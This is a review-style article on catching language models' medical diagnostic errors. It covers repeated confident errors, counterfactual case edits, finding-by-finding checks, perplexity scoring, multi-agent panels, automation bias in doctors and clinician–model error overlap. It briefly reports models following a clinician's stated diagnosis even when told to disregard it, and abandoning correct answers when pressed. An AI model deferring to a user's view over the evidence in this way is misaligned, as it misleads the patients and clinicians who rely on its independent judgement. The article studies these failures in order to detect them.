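Larger models make unanimous errors too. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but errors repeated on all 15 samples stayed about as common or increased slightly. In a separate test of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy detected the varying errors well, with AUROCs of 0.82–0.92, but its AUROCs for the repeated errors were only 0.36–0.54.

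*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which GPT-4.1 answered difficult science questions 50 times each. In 77% of the results, at least 80% of its answers agreed, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more than its smaller version's did, but were no more accurate. Neither study was medical and both used models that are now old, but the repeated tonsillitis answers suggest that the problem remains.

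Asking a different model may help. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated it, although Llama is the larger model and may have known more of the answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong option more often than chance, especially if both are accurate or come from the same company.

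In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) gave seven current systems, including Claude Fable 5 and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, 32 real medical cases, nearly all with an X-ray or other image. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. This result probably overstates how often models share errors, because the researchers picked cases meant to defeat pattern matching and took several of the wrong options from answers the systems had already given. Across all 32 cases, pairs of systems had the same result, pass or fail, 74% of the time, compared with the 67% expected if they had failed independently.

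### Taking the evidence away

Instead of asking the same question again, one can change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* with seven models that answer yes-or-no questions about medical images. They kept each question but removed the image, replaced it with a black rectangle, or swapped in a scan unrelated to the question.

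| Image | Accuracy | Average confidence | Same answer as with the real image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 76% | 87% | – |
| None | 54% | 79% | 60% |
| Black | 54% | 79% | 57% |
| Unrelated | 56% | 90% | 62% |

With the wrong patient's scan, the models were only slightly more accurate than chance, but they were more confident than with the right scan. Wu and colleagues call this failure "stable wrongness", meaning that a model repeatedly and confidently gives a wrong answer without valid evidence. The last column is weaker support than the confidence figures, because two unrelated yes-or-no answers would match about half the time.

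They turned the idea into a warning score that compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the real image with those for a missing, black, noisy or blurred one. A simple statistical model, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, learns which shifts in probability go with errors. The score had an average AUROC of 0.736, compared with 0.586 for the best score based on repeated sampling. Among answers that the sampling method rated as reliable, 32% were wrong when the new score was high and 11% when it was low.

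Checking whether the answer stayed the same worked poorly, with an AUROC of 0.538. Measuring the shift in the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" worked much better, with an AUROC of 0.711, so most of the useful signal was in probabilities that patients normally can't see. The method also needs a question with two opposing answers, and Wu and colleagues limit their claims to yes-or-no questions.

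### Changing how long the pain lasts

The Horner case can take the same form if the question is whether cluster headache or carotid dissection caused the eye signs. The pain is constant in one version and comes in short attacks in the other, but the versions are otherwise identical. A user can give the model each version ten times, each time in a new chat, and compare how often it picks each diagnosis.

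| "Cluster headache" with constant pain | "Cluster headache" with short attacks | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | The time course had no visible effect, so a doctor should review the case |
| 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | The model used the time course |
| 0 of 10 | 0 of 10, with dissection named each time | The model may be putting the dangerous cause first |

If a finding decides between two causes, a model that gives the same diagnosis for both versions of the case must be wrong about one of them, though not necessarily about the actual patient. Naming dissection both times may be sensible, since it follows the American Academy of Ophthalmology's advice on a painful Horner syndrome.

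Ten answers can also be too few to reveal a real shift. If a model's probability of answering "cluster headache" drops from 99.9% to 97%, it will usually give that answer all ten times in both versions. A hospital with access to word probabilities could see the drop, though a finding this important should lower the probability much more. The hospital should also change an irrelevant detail, such as whether the man wears reading glasses, to check that the answers don't shift for no reason.

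Deleting a finding is a less reliable test than replacing it with its opposite. Bolla and colleagues had models list the clinical factors behind each answer, then removed these factors from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. Bolla and colleagues conclude that the models' explanations often leave out the factors that determined the answer, but an answer may also stay the same because the patient's remaining findings support the same diagnosis. Removing a factor changed right answers less often than wrong ones (21% against 40%), so an unchanged answer is not suspect for that reason alone. Models also give less consistent answers when they are wrong, so some of the wrong answers might have changed even without a deletion.

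The test's main weakness is that someone has to know which finding matters. A patient who doesn't know that constant pain is evidence against cluster headache can't set up the test, and a doctor who does know hardly needs it. Models can't yet reliably write the altered case themselves. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six models had to make a small, medically plausible change that would shift the answer to a given alternative, and they succeeded in 228 of 900 attempts. In most failed attempts, the change was plausible but didn't shift the answer as required. A hospital could avoid this problem by having specialists list in advance the findings that distinguish commonly confused conditions.

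*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which models edit the case as part of making a diagnosis. Several copies of a model act as specialists, change selected findings, measure how much their confidence in each diagnosis shifts, and use the results in their discussion. This raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 13 percentage points over ordinary step-by-step reasoning, to 39%. Stronger models gained less. The study tested whether the edits improve diagnoses, so it doesn't show how well they would warn of a wrong one.

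Newer models seem to respond better to a changed finding. For *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote 217 pairs of cases about mothers and children, changing as few details as possible to alter the diagnosis. After getting the original case right, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each got the altered one wrong about 26% of the time, compared with 50% for GLM-5. These figures include every wrong answer, so the share that kept the old diagnosis may be lower. Changing the deciding finding is a more useful test when a model usually responds to such changes, because an unchanged answer is then unusual.

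## Can a separate check of diagnosis against findings catch the error?

Changing the deciding finding helps only someone who already knows which finding that is. A more general check is to go through all the findings and judge how well the proposed diagnosis explains each one. A doctor, a second model, or the same model in a new chat can do this. The check doesn't rely on differences between the model's answers, so in principle it can catch an error that appears in all of them.

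### The check step by step

The checker lists every finding in the case, including relevant absences, before looking at the diagnosis. Otherwise it may list only the findings that fit the diagnosis. It then compares the diagnosis with a few alternatives, marking how each one relates to each finding. A diagnosis explains a finding if it makes the finding more likely than usual, conflicts with it if it makes the finding unlikely, and is neutral if it makes little difference. These marks are rough likelihood ratios.

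For the 61-year-old man with the torn artery, the table might look like this.

| Finding | Cluster headache | Carotid dissection | Brainstem stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drooping right eyelid, small right pupil | Explains | Explains | Explains |
| Pain behind the right eye | Explains | Explains | Neutral |
| Pain spreading to the jaw | Neutral | Explains | Neutral |
| Constant pain for three to four days | Conflicts | Explains | Neutral |
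| Hard fall a few days before the pain | Neutral | Explains | Neutral |
| No change in sensation | Neutral | Neutral | Conflicts |

The next step is to list what the proposed diagnosis leaves unexplained. For cluster headache, that is the constant pain, the fall and the pain's spread to the jaw. The table marks the last two as neutral, so they are only weak evidence against the diagnosis, but the constant pain conflicts with it. Counting the marks would hide that conflict. If the man also had a watering eye and a runny nose, cluster headache would gain two "explains" marks, but three days of steady pain would still not fit.

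The last step is to name a test that would distinguish between the leading candidates. Here, that test is a scan of the neck arteries. Eye drops that locate the damaged neuron would not tell the two diagnoses apart. But one clear scan may not settle the question, as Candeloro and colleagues' patient showed.

The check depends as much on the rival diagnoses as on the findings. If the only findings are the drooping eyelid and the small pupil, a check of cluster headache alone would find no conflict. When three candidates are compared side by side, their columns are identical, which shows that the recorded findings don't favour any of them.

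Absent findings need particular care. "No change in sensation" counts against a brainstem stroke only if someone asked about sensation or tested it. Models also use absent findings in ways that make no medical sense. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026), reviewers judged whether individual findings had affected a model's diagnoses in a plausible way. In some cases, they found that a lack of recent travel increased the support for unrelated diseases. In others, details about the skin affected a diagnosis of influenza or a groin hernia. The reviewers judged these steps separately from the final answer because a correct diagnosis can rest on an invalid step.

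### Scoring the fit with a second model

Filling in such a table takes many separate judgements. It is simpler to have a second model read the case and give each diagnosis a single score for how well it follows. In *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, Hirosawa and colleagues (September 2026) tested this on 392 published cases. They gave the scoring model the case up to the point of diagnosis, added the words "The final diagnosis is", and measured how predictable each candidate diagnosis was as the next text.

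The measure is conditional perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the diagnosis, and pᵢ is the probability of each token given the case and the tokens before it. A lower score means a more predictable diagnosis. Suppose that, given the case of the man with the torn artery, the scoring model assigns "cluster" a probability of 0.10 and then "headache" 0.90. The perplexity is 1 ÷ √(0.10 × 0.90), or about 3.3. If "carotid" gets 0.05 and then "dissection" 0.50, the perplexity is about 6.3, so cluster headache scores better. Part of its advantage comes from how easy "headache" is to predict after "cluster", regardless of the patient's findings.

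The candidates came from lists of ten diagnoses that Llama 2, Bard and GPT-4 had produced in 2023. Physicians had marked 823 candidates as correct and 10,875 as incorrect. The AUROC over all candidates was a moderate 0.666. The table shows the more revealing comparison, which is between candidates within each list. It covers only lists that contained the correct diagnosis, and its last column is calculated from the study's counts.

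| Source of the list | Right diagnosis beats the average wrong one | Beats the median wrong one | Beats every wrong one | The model itself had ranked it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 91% | 70% | 25% | 42% |
| Bard | 88% | 68% | 24% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 74% | 24% | 63% |

The first column of results looks impressive because a few far-fetched diagnoses with enormous perplexities raise the average, which makes it easy to beat. The right diagnosis had a lower perplexity than every wrong one in only about a quarter of lists. That is better than the one in ten expected from chance, but re-sorting GPT-4's lists by perplexity would have reduced its correct first choices from 63% to 24%. Hirosawa and colleagues therefore advise against using perplexity alone to rank or filter diagnoses.

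This gap matters most for the errors that need catching. Nobody is likely to tell the man with the torn artery that he has one of the far-fetched conditions. A poorly fitting diagnosis tends to be the strongest wrong candidate, because its name is well known and the case contains many of the words that usually appear with it. A score based on how predictable the text is will tend to favour it for the same reasons the first model chose it.

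The wording of a diagnosis also affects its score. In one case, "metastatic pancreatic adenocarcinoma" scored 9.0, better than the 12.2 for the published report's more specific diagnosis, a soft tissue metastasis from that cancer. Perplexity was still linked to correctness after adjustment for length, word frequency and overlap with the case text. But Hirosawa and colleagues did not score the diagnoses against other patients' cases, a control they recommend for future work. If "cluster headache" scored just as well after a description of a broken leg, the score would reflect the name rather than how well the diagnosis fit the patient.

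The scoring model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was very small, and a larger one might do better. But even an accurate score would be a single number, and a doctor could not tell from it that the problem was how long the pain had lasted.

### A panel with a built-in critic

Microsoft's MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator) looks for conflicting findings while it is still making the diagnosis. One model plays five doctors. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes their roles. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and revises it as results arrive. The second picks up to three tests per round and gives little value to a test that could not rule out any candidate. The third, "Dr. Challenger", watches for a diagnosis that the others have accepted too early and presents the evidence against it. The fourth keeps costs down, and the fifth checks that the reasoning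 is consistent and the requested tests exist.

The panel starts with a short summary of the case. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a preprint on the system, explains that a "gatekeeper" model holds the rest and reveals findings only when asked. The peer-reviewed study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), the panel correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for general physicians who could look things up. On 325 emergency department cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

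One journal case shows what the panel is meant to do. Over several months, a patient had repeated falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and tooth loss. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation that combined several factors. A nerve disorder could explain the falls and weakness and didn't strictly conflict with the other findings, but it left the bruising, bleeding gums and tooth loss unexplained. The panel connected these symptoms with a past gastric bypass and a diet low in fruit, both in the patient's history. It suggested scurvy, a lack of vitamin C, which a blood test confirmed.

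This is a chosen example, and any of the roles could have made the connection. The overall gain was modest. Plain GPT-5 diagnosed 78.9% of the journal cases correctly, and the panel added 4.3 percentage points. On 304 cases, that is about 13 more correct diagnoses, or roughly 51 errors instead of 64.

It is unclear how much of this comes from Dr. Challenger, because the 4.3 points reflect all five roles together. The challenger's own contribution could even be larger than 4.3 points if the pressure to save money led the panel to miss some correct diagnoses. The best indirect evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' counter-evidence test, in which a devil's advocate without any documents changed no answers. A challenger who only objects may therefore achieve little, but Dr. Challenger has an advantage because the panel can respond to an objection by asking another question or ordering a test.

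The comparison with doctors is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, points out that specialists or teams normally handle such cases, but the doctors in the study were general physicians working alone. Сизов adds that much of the improvement in the study came from stronger underlying models, and that the panel added a further gain.

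The simulation also simplifies hospital work. If the panel requested a result that the original record lacked, the system generated one to fit the case. Every finding was provided as clear text, so nobody had to notice it in a patient first. Microsoft plans to have emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center talk to the system directly and to compare its assessments with doctors' independent ones. That would test whether the panel can obtain the findings it needs as well as reason about them.

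### Rare syndromes and gene databases

The checker may lack information about which findings belong to which rare syndrome, but databases can supply it. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) describes liteOdyssey, in which an ordinary language model follows a written procedure and consults public databases of genes, diseases and research papers.

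The system first infers the likely family of diseases from the most specific findings. It then searches for genes linked to the patient's findings, weighting each finding by one divided by the number of genes linked to it, so that rarer findings count more. Piezogenic papules (small fatty bumps on the heels) are linked to three genes and get a weight of about 0.33, while seizures are linked to more than 400 and get less than 0.0025. The system then looks up the diseases that each gene causes and compares their descriptions with the patient's whole case.

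The procedure includes much of the finding-by-finding check. The model must check whether its first idea explains each group of findings, name any group left over, and search for other possible causes of that group. According to the procedure, such a mismatch "may be the most important clue in the case". The model must treat absent findings as weak evidence, since case descriptions are often incomplete. It must also search the literature for the findings without naming the disease it favours. A search for "cluster headache small pupil" will return articles about cluster headache whatever the patient has, while a search for "small pupil, drooping eyelid, constant pain" might lead to dissection.

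Two cases show how this procedure can override a familiar label. One patient had Cornelia de Lange syndrome type 3, a rare form of a genetic condition. Without the procedure, GPT-5.4 recognised the family of syndromes but chose type 1, the best-known form. This is the same error as naming Horner syndrome but getting its cause wrong. With the procedure, the model searched again for the most telling features, including curly eyelashes, thumbs set close to the wrist and short hand bones, and ranked type 3 first.

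The other patient had Myhre syndrome, but the unaided model listed several better-known bone disorders instead. The full system found the responsible gene and then compared Myhre syndrome with its closest alternative. Only Myhre syndrome accounted for the thickened skull, enlarged parts of the vertebrae, short fingers and stiff joints.

In a third case, the check made the answer worse. The unaided model correctly and confidently diagnosed Nijmegen breakage syndrome, but the full system found a near-identical condition in the literature and ranked it first with moderate confidence. Nguyen and colleagues report that the system replaced the unaided model's correct diagnosis with a wrong one in only 1.4–2.4% of cases, and that 82% of these errors came with low or moderate confidence. Lower confidence is a useful warning of such errors only if the system gives most of its correct diagnoses with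 high confidence.

The researchers added the components one at a time to find out what produced the gains. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 ranked the right disease first in three sets of published cases.

| What the model had | 370 LIRICAL cases | 150 cases of recent or poorly indexed diseases | 573 further cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The findings only | 34% | 6% | 10% |
| Plus an improved prompt | 37% | 5% | 10% |
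| Plus access to the databases | 45% | 31% | 49% |
| Plus the full procedure and its search tools | 56% | 61% | 56% |

The improved prompt barely helped, although an early draft asked for the evidence for and against each disease. This suggests that a model gains little from filling in the table from memory when it doesn't know the diseases well. Access to the databases made a large difference, and the procedure with its tools added more. These results don't show how much of the effect came from the written rules and how much from the better search tools.

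The gains were much smaller in real patients. The researchers also tested the system on 515 people whose diseases had gone undiagnosed in ordinary medical care until a specialist network identified them. The share with the right disease ranked first rose only from 16.7% to 20.4%. Physicians graded a sample without knowing which system had produced each list, and estimated that the full system gave the exact diagnosis for 31.8% of patients, compared with 26.6% for the plain model.

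### Was there enough evidence to decide?

A check of the findings on record can't reveal that a decisive test is missing. Dai, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *CDEG*, examined how often such a test is missing. They had models work through 200 hospital cases step by step, requesting tests and records before giving a diagnosis. They then sorted 117 wrong diagnoses by the evidence the model had at the end.

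| Evidence when the model gave its diagnosis | Wrong diagnoses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Key evidence missing | 59 | 50% |
| Key evidence available but not properly used | 44 | 38% |
| Evidence conflicting | 14 | 12% |

Marking each finding could most directly catch the 44 errors in the second row. In the 59 cases in the first row, the table might show no problem, and only the last step, naming a test that would separate the candidates, could help. The total of 117 matches the error count for Gemini 3 Flash, the weakest of the four models on these hospital cases, so the shares may differ for the other three.

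To build their remedy, Dai and colleagues ran each of 573 earlier cases four times and paired failed runs with similar successful runs on the same patient. Differences between the two runs suggested which evidence had mattered. GPT-5.5 then compared the two diagnoses with and without each piece of evidence, or with emphasis on a piece that the failed run had overlooked. The researchers stored only the evidence that changed which diagnosis it favored. With a new patient, the system uses these entries to prompt the model to obtain a missing test or reconsider a neglected finding. For example, an entry for Horner syndrome might link the duration of the pain and a neck scan to a change in diagnosis from cluster headache to dissection.

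They compared this with simply telling the model to reconsider its reasoning.

| Model | Alone | Told to reconsider | With specific reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 47.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.0% | 43.0% | 56.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.5% | 58.0% | 61.0% |

Asking the models to reconsider lowered accuracy for two of the four. The published rates imply that GPT-5.6 Luna corrected 16 wrong diagnoses and changed 30 right ones to wrong ones, so a patient who types "are you sure?" may make the answer worse. The specific reminders raised accuracy for every model but also introduced errors. With them, Gemini 3 Flash corrected 39 wrong diagnoses and changed 16 right ones to wrong ones. Some of these changes would probably have happened anyway, since a model's answers vary between runs.

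The choice of evidence mattered most. When the researchers skipped the step that tested whether a piece of evidence changed the preferred diagnosis, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell by nearly ten points to 43.5%, hardly better than it scored alone. With only 200 cases, a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance, but a drop this large is less likely to be.

A model may also have the right evidence on record without basing its diagnosis on it. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) tests for this by removing one source of evidence at a time and repeating the diagnosis. In 37 patients with pancreatitis, an inflamed pancreas, removing two blood tests for the disease lowered accuracy by 54 points, and removing any other source made no difference, so the diagnosis did seem to rest on the right evidence. Across all cases, removing the physical examination changed accuracy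 by no more than 1.3 points, perhaps because scans and blood tests usually settled the diagnosis. But in a painful Horner syndrome, doctors order the scan because of the history and examination.

Hospitals could also use the sufficiency of the evidence to choose which diagnoses a person should review. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) explores this approach. In one set of 225 cases, the model got 31 wrong in all five runs. An investigator read its reasoning in those 31 cases and recorded whether it had mentioned the right disease, whether it had listed alternatives, and whether it had given a definite diagnosis without a key confirmatory test. A reviewer could check the last two for any new diagnosis, because they don't require knowing the right answer. A high sufficiency score doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis,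 however. The study also examined high-scoring cases that the model got wrong in the first run but right in most of the others, which repeated sampling could have caught.

### Will the checker repeat the mistake?

One objection is that the checker may repeat the first model's mistake. If a model wrongly treats cluster headaches as able to last for days, it will mark three days of pain as "explains", and the table will make the wrong diagnosis look better supported than before. The objection is strongest when the same model does both jobs, as in Microsoft's panel. Mehandru and colleagues' emergency cases also support it, because GPT-5.2's rankings followed from its own judgements of the evidence, and the errors were in those judgements.

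The objection is weaker when the model has the relevant fact but fails to use it. Gemini 2.5 Pro inferred that the woman's cough had begun before her first pill but still gave the pill as the cause. A checker that had to write "conflicts" next to that finding might have blocked that answer.

A different model may also suggest different diagnoses, and *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on this variety. When several models each listed five possible rare diseases after a patient's first visit, any two lists shared only about one or two entries on average. A system trained to combine the models' answers found the right diagnosis in 26–51% of the cases that a given model had got wrong, but in only 15% of the cases that at least ten models had got wrong. A second model is therefore most useful when the error is specific to the first, and much less useful when nearly all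 models get the case wrong. The combined system also had an advantage over an ordinary second opinion, because it had learned from cases with known answers which models to trust.

None of these studies measured how often a finding-by-finding table catches a wrong diagnosis and how often it rejects a right one. Paired cases like those in MedEinst could test this directly. The checker would receive the same diagnosis for both versions of a case and should accept it for one and reject it for the other.

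### What a list of findings leaves out

The check also depends on its first step, because later steps can't restore a deciding finding that the list leaves out. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much information a list can lose. Its rare-disease model ranked the right diagnosis first in 68.4% of 4,306 hospital cases when it read the full records, but in 19.2% when it received only the findings that a program had extracted and translated into standard medical terms.

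The drop came both from findings the program missed and from findings the standard terms could not express. Yang and colleagues mention family history, scan results, response to treatment and the course of the disease over time. The course over time distinguishes dissection from cluster headache. A program that reduced the man's history to "eye pain, drooping eyelid, small pupil" would remove the one finding that conflicts with the wrong diagnosis. The drop would probably be smaller for a general model, because this one had trained on full records from the same hospitals. Still, a safer list would keep the patient's own words next to each finding, especially about when something started and how long it lasted.

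Extraction can also add irrelevant findings. Exomiser, an older program that matches findings to diseases, was tested on the patients with the most relevant findings. It ranked the right diagnosis in its top five for about 13% of them when given everything the extractor had found, and for 43% when given only the relevant findings. The researchers used the confirmed diagnosis to decide which findings were relevant, so nobody could make the same selection for a new patient.

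Even a perfect list of findings has to be compared with a reliable source. In 55% of Yang and colleagues' records, at most one extracted finding exactly matched the database's entry for the patient's actual disease. A checker that treated every unmatched finding as a conflict would reject many correct diagnoses. Nguyen and colleagues guard against this by not allowing the model to count a missing entry against a disease, because one of their databases has expert reviews for only about 1,680 of some 20,000 genes.

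Reference works for doctors also have gaps. A checker that used only StatPearls' first line about Raeder syndrome would mark the man's normal sensation as neutral, but the full entry shows that it conflicts with the diagnosis.

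## Do doctors and patients notice a wrong diagnosis?

Most of the checks described so far end by passing a doubtful case to a person, which helps only if that person notices the error. A doctor who reads "cluster headache" above the history of the man with the torn artery has all the findings needed to reject that diagnosis, but may still accept it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own better judgement.

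### Forty-four doctors and three planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether doctors notice a language model's errors. Forty-four physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual references. Half the physicians received the original recommendations, and the other half received a version in which the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician describes these errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

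Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The loss was 14 points, and plausibly between 8 and 20, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The 14 points also seem to be an average over all six cases. If the doctors did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, they lost about 28 points on the other three.

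The trial had no group without AI, which makes the 14-point loss harder to interpret. Even doctors who ignored the wrong advice would have scored lower than colleagues who had correct advice. An American trial gives a rough idea of how much such help raises scores. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues found that a customised GPT-4 raised clinicians' scores on written cases from 75% to between 82% and 85%. If correct advice raised the Pakistani trial's scores by 7 to 10 points, going without it on half the cases would lower the average by 3.5 to 5 points. Automation bias would then account for most of the loss, although the two trials used different doctors and scoring.

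The reasoning score mostly measures the final diagnosis. The trial's first registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), allows up to 2 points for the top diagnosis, the same as for all the findings that support a single candidate diagnosis. But a later record, reproduced by Syfrah (2025), allows up to 18 points for the top diagnosis and 1 for each correct finding. The published result therefore can't show whether the doctors overlooked the conflicting findings or saw them and trusted ChatGPT anyway.

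### Why a partly fitting label is hard to reject

A hurried doctor might check "cluster headache" against only two of the six findings listed earlier for the man with the torn artery. Only the constant pain conflicts with the label, so a doctor who picks two findings at random will miss the conflict two times in three. If the chatbot had answered "gout", either finding would probably have raised doubts. In practice, doctors may miss the conflict more often, because a fluent explanation will mention the eyelid and the pupil and may leave out how long the pain has lasted.

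Qazi and colleagues' trial only suggests that this happens. It compared advice with and without planted errors and had no group that received absurd errors instead of plausible ones.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead researcher's department, describes a study of how an AI's explanations affect people's skin diagnoses. Nearly 800 people took part, from laypeople to primary care physicians. The explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. This is good evidence that a fluent explanation can mislead people who lack the knowledge to check it. The article doesn't report whether a partly fitting diagnosis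 misled people more than an absurd one.

The form of the advice may matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, most of them with advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model when the model was wrong.

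| Form of the advice | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 63–80% for the first on the list |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30% |

The result for ranked lists is surprising because a list is supposed to keep doctors considering several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop thinking about what is missing because a list of five options looks complete. But GPT-4 also made different mistakes in each format. Its first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases when it wrote a list and in four when it reasoned step by step, and some of the extra errors may have been harder to spot.

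Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The reasoning may not have helped them catch errors, because radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses about as often when the model gave hardly any explanation. The advantage also disappeared when only cases where the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three were included.

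### When doctor and model miss the same case

Even a doctor who resists automation bias can't correct an error that they would have made themselves. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) argue that hospitals should therefore ask whether a model and its reviewers are wrong about the same patients, as well as how accurate each is.

Doctors and models might make the same mistakes because some cases are ambiguous or unusual enough to be hard for anyone to diagnose. In mammography, for example, tumours that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. Models also learn from text written by people and may pick up their habits. Software engineers found a similar problem in the 1980s, when they ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance.

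Amoei and colleagues cite a study of 2,133 written cases in which models' errors were more like one another than like doctors' errors. This suggests that a doctor may be better than a second model at checking a model's diagnosis.

In *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, Nadkarni and Omar show that one vivid detail can mislead both clinicians and language models, though not equally often. They gave 47 clinicians, some of them medical students, and 22 models the same 21 cases with and without such a detail. In one example from the larger set of cases, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and aching muscles for five days. The most probable diagnosis is an ordinary respiratory infection, but the added detail that he has just returned from Nigeria suggests malaria.

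| | Chose the tempting diagnosis without the detail | With the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2% | 28% |
| All models | 1% | 85% |
| Three leading models | 0.1% | 59% |

In many of these cases, a clinician who had not seen the model's answer would have disagreed with it. The models might do better in a clinic than they did here, because only the most probable diagnosis counted as correct. A careful doctor would test a feverish traveller for malaria even if a cold were more likely. The researchers had also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have lowered their scores.

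Doctors and models can also influence each other, so their diagnoses are no longer independent. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when the model answered first, and in 48% when it had already seen the clinician's answer. The model sometimes followed that answer even when told to disregard it. If a doctor types "I think this is cluster headache" and the model replies "cluster headache", its agreement is very weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

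According to *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, radiologists who saw an AI's predictions made less use of patient history that the AI had not seen. This is worrying because such information is often the reviewer's main advantage over the AI.

### Measuring the overlap

Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure the overlap on its own cases before adopting a model. Clinicians record their diagnoses before seeing the model's. A fixed version of the model then receives the same information, and the hospital compares both answers with a reference diagnosis. The table shows their invented example of 1,000 cases.

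| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 | 15 |

Of 1,000 cases, the clinicians are wrong in 95 (9.5%) and the model in 75 (7.5%). If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075 × 1,000, or about 7 cases. Both are actually wrong in 15, which is 2.1 times as many. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital set a limit on these shared errors in advance, for example 1.2 times the expected number, with a stricter limit for cases where an error could cause serious harm.

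This ratio helps detect linked errors, but it is a poor basis for rejecting a model. In the example, the model is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinicians got wrong. If the errors were independent, it would have been right in about 88, so the overlap removes about eight possible corrections. The 60 cases that only the model got wrong deserve at least as much attention, because automation bias could lead clinicians to adopt the model's errors.

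The limit is also hard to apply. The researchers calculated that a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could establish a reliable reference diagnosis for 20,000 patients.

When the clinician's diagnosis differs from the model's, Amoei and colleagues would send the case to a second clinician who has not been involved. In the example, at least 140 of every 1,000 patients would need this review. If both diagnoses are "cluster headache", nobody reviews the case, even though they could both be wrong.

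The proposal is untested, and Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a table. They recommend a second audit once clinicians are using the model, because the first can show only which errors the model could have caught, not whether clinicians would have acted on its output.

### When the model checks the clinician

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried the opposite arrangement, in which the clinician makes the diagnosis and a model checks it. As the clinician fills in the patient's record, a tool called AI Consult automatically sends the notes to GPT-4o, then shows green for no problems, yellow for minor ones or red for critical ones. Clinicians can ignore the result. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician, Njeri, who credits the tool with helping her find a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home.

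Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested AI Consult in 16 clinics between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The clinicians were clinical officers, who train for three years and often work without a senior colleague to consult. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to use the tool and 51 to work without it, and the main analysis covered 9,347 patients.

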